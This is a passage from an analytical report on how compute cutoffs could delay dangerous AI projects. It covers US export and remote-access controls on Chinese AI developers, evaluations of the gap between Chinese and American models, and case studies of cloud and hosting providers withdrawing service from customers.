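Nobody knows how much compute a particular dangerous capability needs, so k is uncertain. If the true requirement is ten times higher than people think, the developer waits 15 months longer at a g of 6. If it is ten times lower, a developer that people thought was more than a year away may already have enough compute.

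Luck and skill also affect the delay. Mertens and colleagues compared models from the same developers, allowing for size and release date, and found that the best tenth used compute at least 41 times as efficiently as the worst tenth. At a g of 6, that difference equals about two years of waiting, so an average rate is a poor predictor of when any one project will finish. Ho and colleagues also lacked the data to check whether g is the same for large runs as for small ones, so they had to assume it is.

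All these studies measure performance on benchmarks, and a model that answers exam questions as well as its predecessor may be worse at the long, messy work of an actual attack. Most also leave out the compute developers use after pretraining, about which little is public.

The formula is least reliable over long periods, where it gives its most alarming results. *The Closing Window* warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Taken literally, the formula implies that 90 days on one H100 would match the earlier example's run on 60,000 H100s after ten years if g is 3, six years if g is 6 and four years if g is 16. But a single chip can only train a small model, and Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than the one it learned from kept the same broad range of abilities.

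### Running a model instead of training it

Taking away the chips that run a finished model works faster than interrupting a training run, but the protection ends as soon as the developer has machines again. If the developer gets its cluster back after three months, it can restart a finished model the same day, but would still have to complete an interrupted training run.

How much a cutoff protects against a harm depends on how much compute the harm requires. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* cites research in which language models wrote working exploits for software flaws for about $24 each. No realistic cutoff would stop an attacker from getting that much compute. A project that needs thousands of copies of a model working around the clock, such as fully automated AI research, is much more vulnerable. If it loses nine tenths of its chips, it can run only about a tenth as many copies, and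 spreading them across many small providers may be its only way to recover.

Better algorithms also weaken this kind of cutoff over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance was falling by 5× to 10× a year. Part of that came from cheaper hardware and competition, and the paper estimated that better algorithms accounted for around 3× a year. At 3× a year, a developer left with a tenth of its chips would need about 25 months to be able to do as much as it could before the cutoff.

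Training is also hard to separate from serving customers. Denain and Wu point out that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, consists largely of running the model. Generating data to train the next model also consists largely of running the current one. A provider that wanted to stop a developer's training but leave its existing service alone would have to make sure that the chips reserved for customers were not also being used for training.

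## Chip and cloud restrictions on Chinese AI developers

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Chinese developers have continued to release strong models since then, so the controls are the largest real-world test of compute restrictions that delay developers without stopping them.

The US government restricts these companies' access to chips and cloud computing because they are Chinese and because it wants to keep a military and commercial advantage. It does not have to show that any project is dangerous, so the controls are not safety cutoffs. They also arrived in stages over four years, which gave companies time to look for alternatives. A sudden cutoff of one developer might cause more delay at first, but that developer could replace its chips more easily if the rest of the market stayed open to it.

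### Four years of controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the first of these restrictions on 7 October 2022 and strengthened them a year later. It wanted to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips, citing their military importance. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI accelerators depend on. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs said the December rules aimed to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, which would make delay a goal of the policy and not just a result of weak enforcement.

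In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule. Nvidia may now sell its H20 and H200 chips to China, but not its newer Blackwell chips, and the US government takes 25% of the sales, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*. The controls have therefore never come close to cutting off China's whole chip supply.

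### Where Chinese developers found chips

Chinese companies rented many of the chips they could not buy. An October 2023 BIS rule barred exporters from sending advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. But it did not expressly address whether the ban covered selling such a company the chips' computing power, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Demand for the chips fell in China and rose in nearby countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips.

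Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment article, reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to rent 15,000 Blackwell chips from a Japanese provider for $1.2 billion. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 in Indonesia. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years. Tan considered these arrangements perfectly legal when he wrote in May 2026.

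The biggest known deal is for about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, which were to serve ByteDance and cost more than $2.5 billion. Each chip is roughly as powerful as two H100s, so this cluster would be more powerful than the 60,000 H100s in the earlier example of a 10^26-operation training run.

Other chips entered China illegally. Epoch AI found trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion of advanced chips being smuggled through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that China had built several large clusters from smuggled hardware, but that these fell far short of what its developers needed for training (republished by Hindustan Times as *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*).

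The models contain technical evidence of the displacement. Before training, a developer initializes a model by filling it with random numbers, whose pattern depends partly on the design of the chip that generates them. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* recovered traces of these patterns from published models. It found that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had used Blackwell chips to initialize six models released since April 2026. Traces in their earlier models matched Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation. The method correctly identified the chips used for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

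The patterns show which chips created the starting numbers, but not where the chips were or how the company got access to them. A developer could also start a model on one kind of chip and train it on another, though this seems unlikely for most of a large run.

Unemployment Labs estimates that each final training run used 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek's older V3 model, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. By comparison, the Colossus 1 data centre that Anthropic rented has 220,000 chips. At the $70,000 per chip that Unemployment Labs assumes, the $3 billion that may have gone through Malaysia would pay for about 43,000 Blackwell chips, or 14 clusters of 3,000. Many of the smuggled chips were probably older and cheaper models, but the comparison shows that a country's best developers can continue with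 a relatively small number of smuggled chips.

If Unemployment Labs is right, roughly as many chips as INF Tech's 2,300 were enough for the final training run of DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of China's best models. That would weaken an argument against cloud controls that Tan reports, which is that renting is a limited problem because 2,300 chips were enough to adjust a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. The argument may still hold for the largest American models.

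### What Washington could see

Chinese companies could also legally rent chips in the United States. Tan thinks they probably do but most likely prefer data centres in third countries, because the US government has more legal and practical power to collect intelligence at home. He infers this preference from limited information, since much less is known about Chinese rentals in the United States than in Asia.

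If he is right, the controls on chip sales moved some Chinese training from hardware in China, where US officials could see little, to foreign data centres, where they could see somewhat more. The companies avoided the places where officials could have seen the most. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. The providers generally say they do not monitor their customers' workloads, but they have the technical means to.

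Tan suggests that the government may have left remote access open partly on purpose. Allowing rentals kept customers for American technology, preserved the option of closing access later, and may have let the government observe Chinese AI companies' work. He considers the value of that intelligence an open question. Officials who knew the answer would be unlikely to publish it, so outsiders cannot tell how much visibility the government would lose by banning rentals.

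### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main provision requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced American chips for use in data centres that supply large amounts of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or any of 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

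The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, BIS's measure of computing power, added up over all the chips the restricted companies can use. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives TechCrunch's conversion of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At the speed assumed in the earlier 10^26 example, 750 H100s would need almost 20 years for that run and a little over nine months to match the 4 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-R1. The threshold is therefore far below what a frontier developer needs, and even the smallest of the five training runs whose size Unemployment Labs estimated would probably exceed it.

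BIS tried to close the obvious gaps:

- **Several sites:** data centres that share work as a single system count together.
- **Intermediaries:** the control covers indirect access, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
- **Models made to order:** a supplier also needs a licence if someone else uses the chips to train models for a restricted company, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.
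- **Chips already installed:** an operator that starts using its existing chips for restricted customers needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing them.

Exporters must ask about a data centre's customers and who owns them. If the operator cannot or will not give enough information, BIS presumes the exporter knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

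Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it is not entirely clear how this provision fits with the rest of the rule. If existing services can continue in the meantime, a developer that already had access to its chips could complete a training run of two to three months before the deadline. The threatened restrictions concern the data centre's future supply, and BIS cannot switch off the chips the data centre already has, as a cloud provider could.

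A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates has its own licence requirement, with an exception for approved organisations.

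Under the rule, BIS can tell an individual company that it needs a licence for particular chips. This is the part of the rule most like a compute cutoff, and BIS could use it against a single data centre without writing a new rule. But BIS can use it only where restricted companies might get the compute, so it would not help against a dangerous project at an American or European developer.

### The dispute over legal authority

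BIS had previously advised that export controls did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law, and considers it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not acted on it by mid-November, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*.

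Tan had written in May that BIS could already restrict foreign data centres by attaching conditions to chip exports, though it had not used this power. The rule therefore seems to have a firmer legal basis for controlling new shipments than for controlling how foreign operators use chips they already own. BIS treats a change in how those chips are used as a new transfer that needs a licence.

Chips inside the United States are a bigger gap in the controls. Tan notes that a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent, so BIS has few tools there. The Remote Access Security Act would cover data centres both abroad and in the United States. Tan warns that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to consider renting in the United States instead.

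BIS also argues that some of the old rentals were already illegal. It says an existing licence requirement applied when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute, and it wants companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals significant but contestable. Earlier in November, Nvidia had told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. That requirement would roughly fit BIS's interpretation.

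The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule. If BIS is reluctant, it could weaken the rule through the licences it grants.

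### The first weeks

Some Chinese companies reacted before the rule existed. In early November a scandal broke over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a woman who had been an executive at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. American officials suspect Megaspeed of helping restricted chips reach China, but it denies diverting any illegally. People who spoke to Reuters for the article in The Business Times said that Chinese AI companies, expecting tighter controls, contacted foreign data centres about reserving capacity, and that traders in China began to stockpile restricted chips. Theory predicts this kind of early response to a threatened cutoff.

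After BIS published the rule, bankers began to reconsider plans to finance chips that Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company, would have used to serve ByteDance. Daniel Nishball of the consulting firm SemiAnalysis told the Wall Street Journal that the rule would "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access". If lenders withdraw because a project might become illegal, the rule can reduce supply before BIS refuses any licences.

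The newspaper's sources also said Chinese companies were already exploring access to data centres in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China. They considered this risky and expected clusters large enough for training to be hard to find. Using these data centres would move some of the work to places where US officials can get information more easily, but the officials would first have to identify the real customer.

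The rule may make AI projects easier to notice in other ways. Data centres now have a strong reason to learn who owns their customers, and exporters have to keep records of the checks. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. These measures would help reveal a large project in a rented data centre, but not one that moves to Chinese chips in China.

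China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised measures to protect the country's interests, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Those measures might resemble the ones China took in 2025, when it restricted rare earth exports, partly because the United States had extended its controls to subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies and partly because of tariffs. The two countries then suspended their restrictions for a year. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the US defence industry needs. A provider that cut off one dangerous developer would probably face less retaliation than the United States did, unless the developer had a powerful government behind it.

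It is too early to see any effect on models. Since mid-November, DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot reads to free up compute for training, but Chinese developers were already short of compute before the rule. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions in July, shortly after releasing its Kimi K3 model, and had to limit use again in October.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated, and CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier.

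CAISI used nine tests covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using a method psychologists developed for exams, which gives each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two. On this scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. By this measure, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

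To express the scores as a lag in time, CAISI fitted trend lines to the best publicly released American and Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. But the gap varied greatly between tests, as these seven of the nine tests show.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
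| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Advanced science problems (FrontierScience) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Mathematics contest (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek reported better results for V4 Pro. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time. CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results and included two that developers could not have trained on, PortBench and the non-public version of ARC-AGI-2. V4 Pro did poorly on both. It may have learned to do well on familiar public tests, or it may be weaker at the long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles that DeepSeek's selection left out.

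CAISI's method has weaknesses. It weights the five areas equally, so the one abstract reasoning test counts as much as all three mathematics contests together, and the one hacking test counts for a fifth of the total. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only some of the exercises. DeepSeek V4 Pro was weak in both abstract reasoning and hacking, so a different weighting could easily shorten the lag. Release dates are also an imperfect measure, because a company may hold back a finished model for months. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which enforces the chip controls, so an independent repeat of the tests would be valuable.

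Even so, the result is close to the average gap of seven months that Epoch AI found between Chinese and American models since 2023. A typical lag of more than a year in broad capabilities therefore seems unlikely, but the two estimates are much weaker evidence about any particular danger. On the hacking exercises, DeepSeek V4 Pro only equalled GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, so its lag in cyberattacks may be longer than eight months.

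DeepSeek publishes the parameters of V4 Pro, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The lag is also a rough measure of how soon a capability spreads from a few American companies to everyone else. If the controls delay Chinese developers that publish their models, they lengthen the adaptation buffer for the whole world. If they extended a five-month lag to eight months, for example, defenders would have 60% more time, provided that no other developer released a comparable model sooner.

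### How much of the lag the controls caused

CAISI measured the eight-month lag but did not try to explain it. The effect of the controls is the difference between that lag and the one Chinese developers would have had without the controls. If the developers would have been five months behind anyway, the controls set them back three months. If they would have been level, the controls set them back eight months, and if they would have been two months ahead, the controls set them back ten.

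After four years of controls, the net delay is probably a matter of months, unless Chinese developers would otherwise have taken a long lead. The gap between Chinese developers and the leaders has stayed roughly steady, which suggests that keeping such controls in place does not add to the delay every year.

There is reasonable evidence that a shortage of compute slows Chinese AI developers. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that research had repeatedly slowed in the past year, partly because they lacked computing capacity. Huawei, which makes China's most powerful AI chips, planned to produce about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than its customers wanted. One of China's largest data centres, which holds many of these chips, has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the United States. Companies have also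 taken legal risks to get Nvidia chips, which they probably wouldn't do if other chips worked as well for them.

But developers can run short of compute without export controls. Anthropic did in 2026, even though it could buy any chip. Chinese developers have less money to spend than their American competitors and have struggled to make profits, so even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, they might not have been able to afford as many.

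A lack of talent or energy is a less likely cause of the lag, since the Wall Street Journal describes China as equal to the United States or better in both. Copying American models and methods shortens the lag and hides some of the effect of having fewer chips. By the earlier delay formula, a developer with 7% of the compute it needed would be about 14 months behind if methods improved tenfold a year. The real lag is shorter, which is consistent with rented chips and copying making up part of the shortfall. However, the size of one data centre is a poor guide to how much compute a whole country's developers can use.

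A fair comparison requires estimating what would have happened without the controls. Researchers could compare the lag before and after October 2022, but there were few comparable models before then. They could also compare Chinese developers with those in Europe or elsewhere that can buy American chips freely, but those companies differ in money, staff and customers too.

Comparisons within China might work better. Unemployment Labs found that the newest models it could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still came from Hopper chips, while four other developers had moved to Blackwell. If those four developers' models improved faster after the change, that would be evidence that access to better chips matters, though not conclusive evidence, because the companies that got the newest chips may also have been the richest or the most ambitious.

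The remote access rule offers a cleaner test because companies that trained mostly on rented foreign chips should lose more from it than companies with hardware at home. If their new models fall behind from the middle of 2027, when developers could release models trained after the February deadline, the rule will be a likely reason. If they don't fall behind, either the companies found other chips or rented compute mattered less than its critics in Washington believed. Licences that BIS grants during this period would make the result harder to interpret.

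### Whether the controls made China more self-reliant

Critics of the controls, including Jensen Huang, argue that China should stay dependent on American technology. On this view, a company that can buy or rent Nvidia chips has little reason to use worse Chinese ones, and when the United States cuts off the better chips, Chinese chip makers gain customers, money and experience they would otherwise lack.

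Several developments in 2026 fit this argument. People familiar with DeepSeek's work told the Wall Street Journal that the company was training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on other specialised AI chips, and Unemployment Labs found no sign of Nvidia hardware in it. Huawei plans two new AI chips for 2027 and more in 2028 and 2029.

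Supporters of the controls reply that China had chosen this course anyway. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, says its leaders intend to steal the technology, build it or both, because they do not want to depend on democratic countries. The Chinese government's behaviour gives this some support. Tan reports that it has required companies to use more domestic chips and was unenthusiastic when the United States offered to sell H200s. This hesitation suggests that it would probably have supported its own industry without any controls. But the controls may themselves have taught it not to rely on American supply, so its recent behaviour does not prove what it would have done without them.

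Both sides may be partly right. Restrictions on finished chips increase demand for Chinese ones, while restrictions on manufacturing equipment make them harder to produce. For now the second effect seems stronger. The Wall Street Journal puts China at least ten years behind in making the best chips, and Huawei cannot meet the demand it already has. Rui Ma, who runs the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks tighter controls could speed up China's chip development but it will "take a while". If the most dangerous AI systems are only a few years away, much of that speedup may come too late to matter.

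The efficiency of Chinese models is weaker evidence. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven tests for which CAISI compared costs. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A chip shortage gives developers a reason to make their models more efficient, but so does competition for customers, and companies' prices may not reflect their costs.

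Controls on renting could also help Chinese chip makers abroad. If checking every customer is expensive, some data centres in Southeast Asia may eventually prefer Chinese chips that come without American conditions. Tan notes that China has too few chips to export many soon, so this risk is also mostly in the future.

The most important drawback of using these controls is that they then become less effective as a last safeguard. Tan argues that the United States can close off remote access only once, and that doing so too early gives up leverage for a small gain. The government closed it off six months after he wrote this, without waiting for a Chinese project that posed an exceptional danger. If DeepSeek can train V5 mainly on Huawei chips, neither an American cloud provider nor Nvidia will be able to delay a dangerous successor by withdrawing hardware. The equipment controls would still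 limit how many such chips China could make, but they take effect over years and could not interrupt a training run already under way.

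## Customers and websites cut off by their providers

Technology companies have withdrawn service from an intelligence unit, a software host, a harassment forum and dozens of sites that sell cyberattacks. These cases are better evidence of how people react to a cutoff than of how many months an AI developer would lose.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2022 Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, reportedly began storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites intelligence sources who said the unit turned to Microsoft because its own infrastructure could not hold an entire population's calls. The Guardian and two Israeli outlets exposed the programme on 6 August 2025. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August and withdrew some services on 25 September, 50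 days after the first article.

Reports give different amounts of data, probably because they measure different things. Berger gives 11,500 terabytes for all the Israeli military data on Microsoft's Dutch servers in July. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* gives up to 8,000 terabytes, which Calcalist describes as the phone calls that Unit 8200 had collected. Both figures come from the Guardian, so they are not independent.

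The unit seems to have used the 50 days to move its data. Ynet relays the Guardian's report that the data left the Netherlands hastily after the article appeared, possibly for Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. ComplexDiscovery reports that the move began within days of publication. Copying 8,000 terabytes takes a little over a week at 100 gigabits a second. At 10 gigabits a second it takes about 74 days, so a customer limited to that speed would have lost some of its data. Fees for taking data out are not much of an obstacle. ITPro's *Microsoft scraps egress fees for Azure* reports that customers who leave Azure can take out unlimited data free, though they first have to file a request that estimates the amount. A provider may therefore learn in advance that a customer is leaving.

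Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The National's *Microsoft disables services to unit in Israel's Ministry of Defence* (2025) quotes him as saying the review had found evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled specific storage and AI subscriptions but kept the rest of its business with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity. A spokesperson for the employees' campaign against the contracts, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), said most of the work remained intact.

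The claim that the cutoff did no operational damage comes from unnamed military officials quoted by several Israeli news outlets, who also said that the unit had expected the move and backed up its data. The backup is plausible, given the long warning, but the officials had an obvious interest in playing down any damage. The unit also lost Microsoft's tools for processing and analysing the data, and it could not simply copy those tools. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* predicted that changing provider would take time and technical effort. It said the unit might analyse intelligence less efficiently in the short term but was unlikely to be paralysed.

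That was a forecast made the day after the cutoff, and no independent measure of the actual effect has turned up. There is also no public confirmation that Amazon took the data. Microsoft was still carrying out its review on 10 October, according to Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025).

There is also no sign that other large providers followed Microsoft. EFF, a digital rights group, wrote to Google and Amazon about their human rights commitments and got no substantive reply from either. Berger thinks security agencies may stop relying on private companies, especially foreign ones, if such cutoffs become common. Israel's prime minister had called for more self-sufficiency in security industries earlier in September.

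Journalists discovered the programme before Microsoft did. In May, a review commissioned by Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the company's technology to target or harm people in Gaza. A provider that learns about a dangerous project from a newspaper is unlikely to surprise the customer with a cutoff, because the customer can read the same article.

### Google Cloud and Railway

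Google Cloud accidentally suspended Railway in May 2026. Railway says that nobody contacted it beforehand, but TechRadar reports that Google had warned affected customers about suspicious activity.

The nine-minute figure for the suspension comes from a timeline that two Railway employees published. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, put the start at 22:20 UTC and the return of access at 22:29. But they also report that Railway's monitoring detected failures at 22:10, so the suspension may have lasted closer to 20 minutes.

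When Google restored the account, Railway's machines were still off and its disks were inaccessible. The first disk came back at 23:09 and the last at 23:54. The network was back at about 01:30, but customers could not deploy new software until around 04:00. As service returned, a surge of requests led GitHub, where many of Railway's customers keep their code, to limit its connection with Railway, which blocked some logins. Railway moved from repair to monitoring at 06:14. InfoQ (2026) reports that customers also could not reach their database backups during the outage, because the only ways to reach them had failed.

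Most of the eight hours therefore went to restarting systems in the right order after Google lifted the suspension. A developer that regained its cluster after a brief cutoff would have similar work to do. The delay would matter much less to a months-long training run than to a company whose customers expect continuous service.

Railway had already moved some of its infrastructure out of Google Cloud after problems in 2024 and 2025, but reportedly still spent an eight-figure sum there each year. In response to the mistaken suspension, which lasted minutes, Railway announced that it would spread its databases across Amazon's cloud and its own hardware, and keep Google only as a backup. If it carries out the plan, Google will lose most of its power to interrupt Railway.

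### The Kiwi Farms forum

Kiwi Farms is the largest and longest-running online forum devoted to harassment, and some of its targets have killed themselves. In August 2022 a member falsely told Canadian police that a trans activist had committed murders, and armed officers went to her home. She started a Twitter campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum.

Cloudflare protects websites against *denial-of-service attacks*, which flood a site with traffic until it stops working. A site with many enemies struggles to stay online without this protection. Cloudflare at first declined to act, then withdrew its protection on 3 September, 12 days after the campaign began. DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, took over and withdrew two days later. A third company, DiamWall, withdrew on 15 September, and several large network operators later refused to carry the forum's traffic. The forum went completely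 offline twice, for about a week in September and another week in October.

In *No Easy Way Out*, Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) measured the effect by comparing daily activity before and after Cloudflare's withdrawal, from July to December 2022. They collected all 10.1 million public posts from the forum's ten-year history, messages from its Telegram channels, posts from its main rival and estimates of web traffic.

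Posts, active users and traffic all fell by roughly half. A randomly chosen day after the withdrawal would have fewer posts than a randomly chosen day before it about 19 times out of 20. That comparison includes the two silent weeks, but activity was still about half its old level after the forum came back. The rival forum showed no significant change, so a general loss of interest in such forums probably doesn't explain the drop.

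The most active members were much more likely to stay. Vu and colleagues define a core made up of the most active 9% of members, who had written about 80% of the posts. Around half of the core stayed, and they kept posting almost as often as before. About 87% of the other members left. Almost 1,500 new people joined after the disruption, and within weeks they were posting about as often as the core. For their first two weeks, their posts scored at least twice as toxic as usual on an automated measure.

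Members of Kiwi Farms moved to Telegram when the forum was offline and returned when it reopened. Cloudflare's withdrawal also gave the forum publicity, and web searches for it briefly rose sevenfold. The activist tweeted that Kiwi Farms was dead and that she was moving on, and within weeks hardly anyone was posting about the campaign against the forum.

The forum's operator was more persistent. He built his own filter against attacks, moved the site to a hosting company he had founded and found other network operators to carry its traffic. The forum recovered in late 2022, but the recovery was less secure than it first appeared. In mid-2023 the forum ran mainly on the dark web, which people can reach only with special software, and its return to the ordinary internet that July was unstable.

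Two smaller episodes in the study are relevant to how a provider should act. In 2021 DreamHost, which had registered the forum's web address, gave it 14 days to find another registrar, and the change did not interrupt the forum. In May 2023 Harica, a Greek organisation, announced that it would revoke the certificates that vouched for the forum's dark-web address. Its support staff received threats, but Harica postponed the decision after someone politely pointed out that only one other organisation issued such certificates. The supplier that was hardest to replace was therefore reluctant to cut the forum off. A compute provider with no real competitors could be similarly reluctant, particularly if it feared a lawsuit or new regulation.

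Vu and colleagues could measure what happened on the forum but not the harassment its members carried out elsewhere. If the core members did most of the harm, halving the number of posts may have reduced the harm by much less than half.

### Sites that sell attacks

Websites called *booters* sell denial-of-service attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Most customers have little technical skill, and some are teenagers who want to disrupt online exams or games. Police have tried several times to shut these sites down with help from the companies that register and host them.

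Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, studied the results from 2014 to 2019. They took their attack counts from decoy computers that attackers tried to use and from the running totals that booters publish as advertising. They then compared each week's count with the number a statistical model predicted from the trend and the season.

Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect on attacks, and takedowns of single booters reduced them only briefly. Broader measures reduced them for longer. In October 2016 HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised, and attacks were lower for the next 13 weeks. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 web addresses and announced three arrests, and attacks were then a third lower for at least ten weeks.

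*DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) reports that one of the seized booters returned at a new address, which was among the world's million most popular websites three days after the seizure. Someone had registered that address in June and left it unused until December.

Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022. The FBI seized the addresses of 48 of the largest booters, about half of all those in operation, and police arrested several suspected operators. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 of the 48 booters returned, half of them within 19 hours.

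A second wave in May 2023 targeted 11 booters, nine of which had returned after the first. All 11 came back, with a median interruption of 42 hours, longer than in the first wave. Once operators had registered a new address, however, they got a site running in a median of two hours, down from eight. They may have been better prepared, though the numbers are too small for a reliable test. They also relied less on American companies, with 69% of the seized addresses registered in the United States, down from 88% in the first wave.

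Vu and colleagues summarize the first wave's effect as a 20% to 40% reduction in attacks, though the drops in their weekly counts range from about 18% in the booters' own totals to 50% on one network of decoys. Attack numbers recovered within about six weeks. Some of the drop may have been seasonal rather than a result of the police action, since attacks often decline around Christmas. The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any of the four datasets.

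Vu and colleagues say the recovery took about as long as in 2018, which does not fit the ten weeks or more that Collier and colleagues found. The difference may come from the data or from how the researchers modeled the end of the effect. Either way, the reduction lasted weeks or a few months.

Individual booters lost much more than the market did. After the first wave, the returning sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the originals. But the two biggest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves, and new small ones appeared, so customers who still wanted attacks could buy them.

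It is hard to say how many operators left for good. Two showed they were quitting by offering their software for sale or looking for freelance work, and the rest disappeared. The researchers tracked booters through their websites and Telegram channels, so they could have missed an operator who started again under a new name. They suspect that takedowns mainly drive out people who were not strongly committed. These were not necessarily the smallest operators, since the police had targeted the largest sites.

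Besides taking away web addresses, the police made arrests, and Britain's National Crime Agency ran fake booters that warned anyone who registered. Users of hacking forums became more worried about arrest. A compute provider cannot arrest anyone, so a cutoff by itself would probably persuade fewer people to quit than these operations did.

### Who came back, and what they lost

| Case | Return | Measured or reported loss |
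|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200, 2025 | Reportedly moved its data before the cutoff | Some storage and analysis tools; cost unknown |
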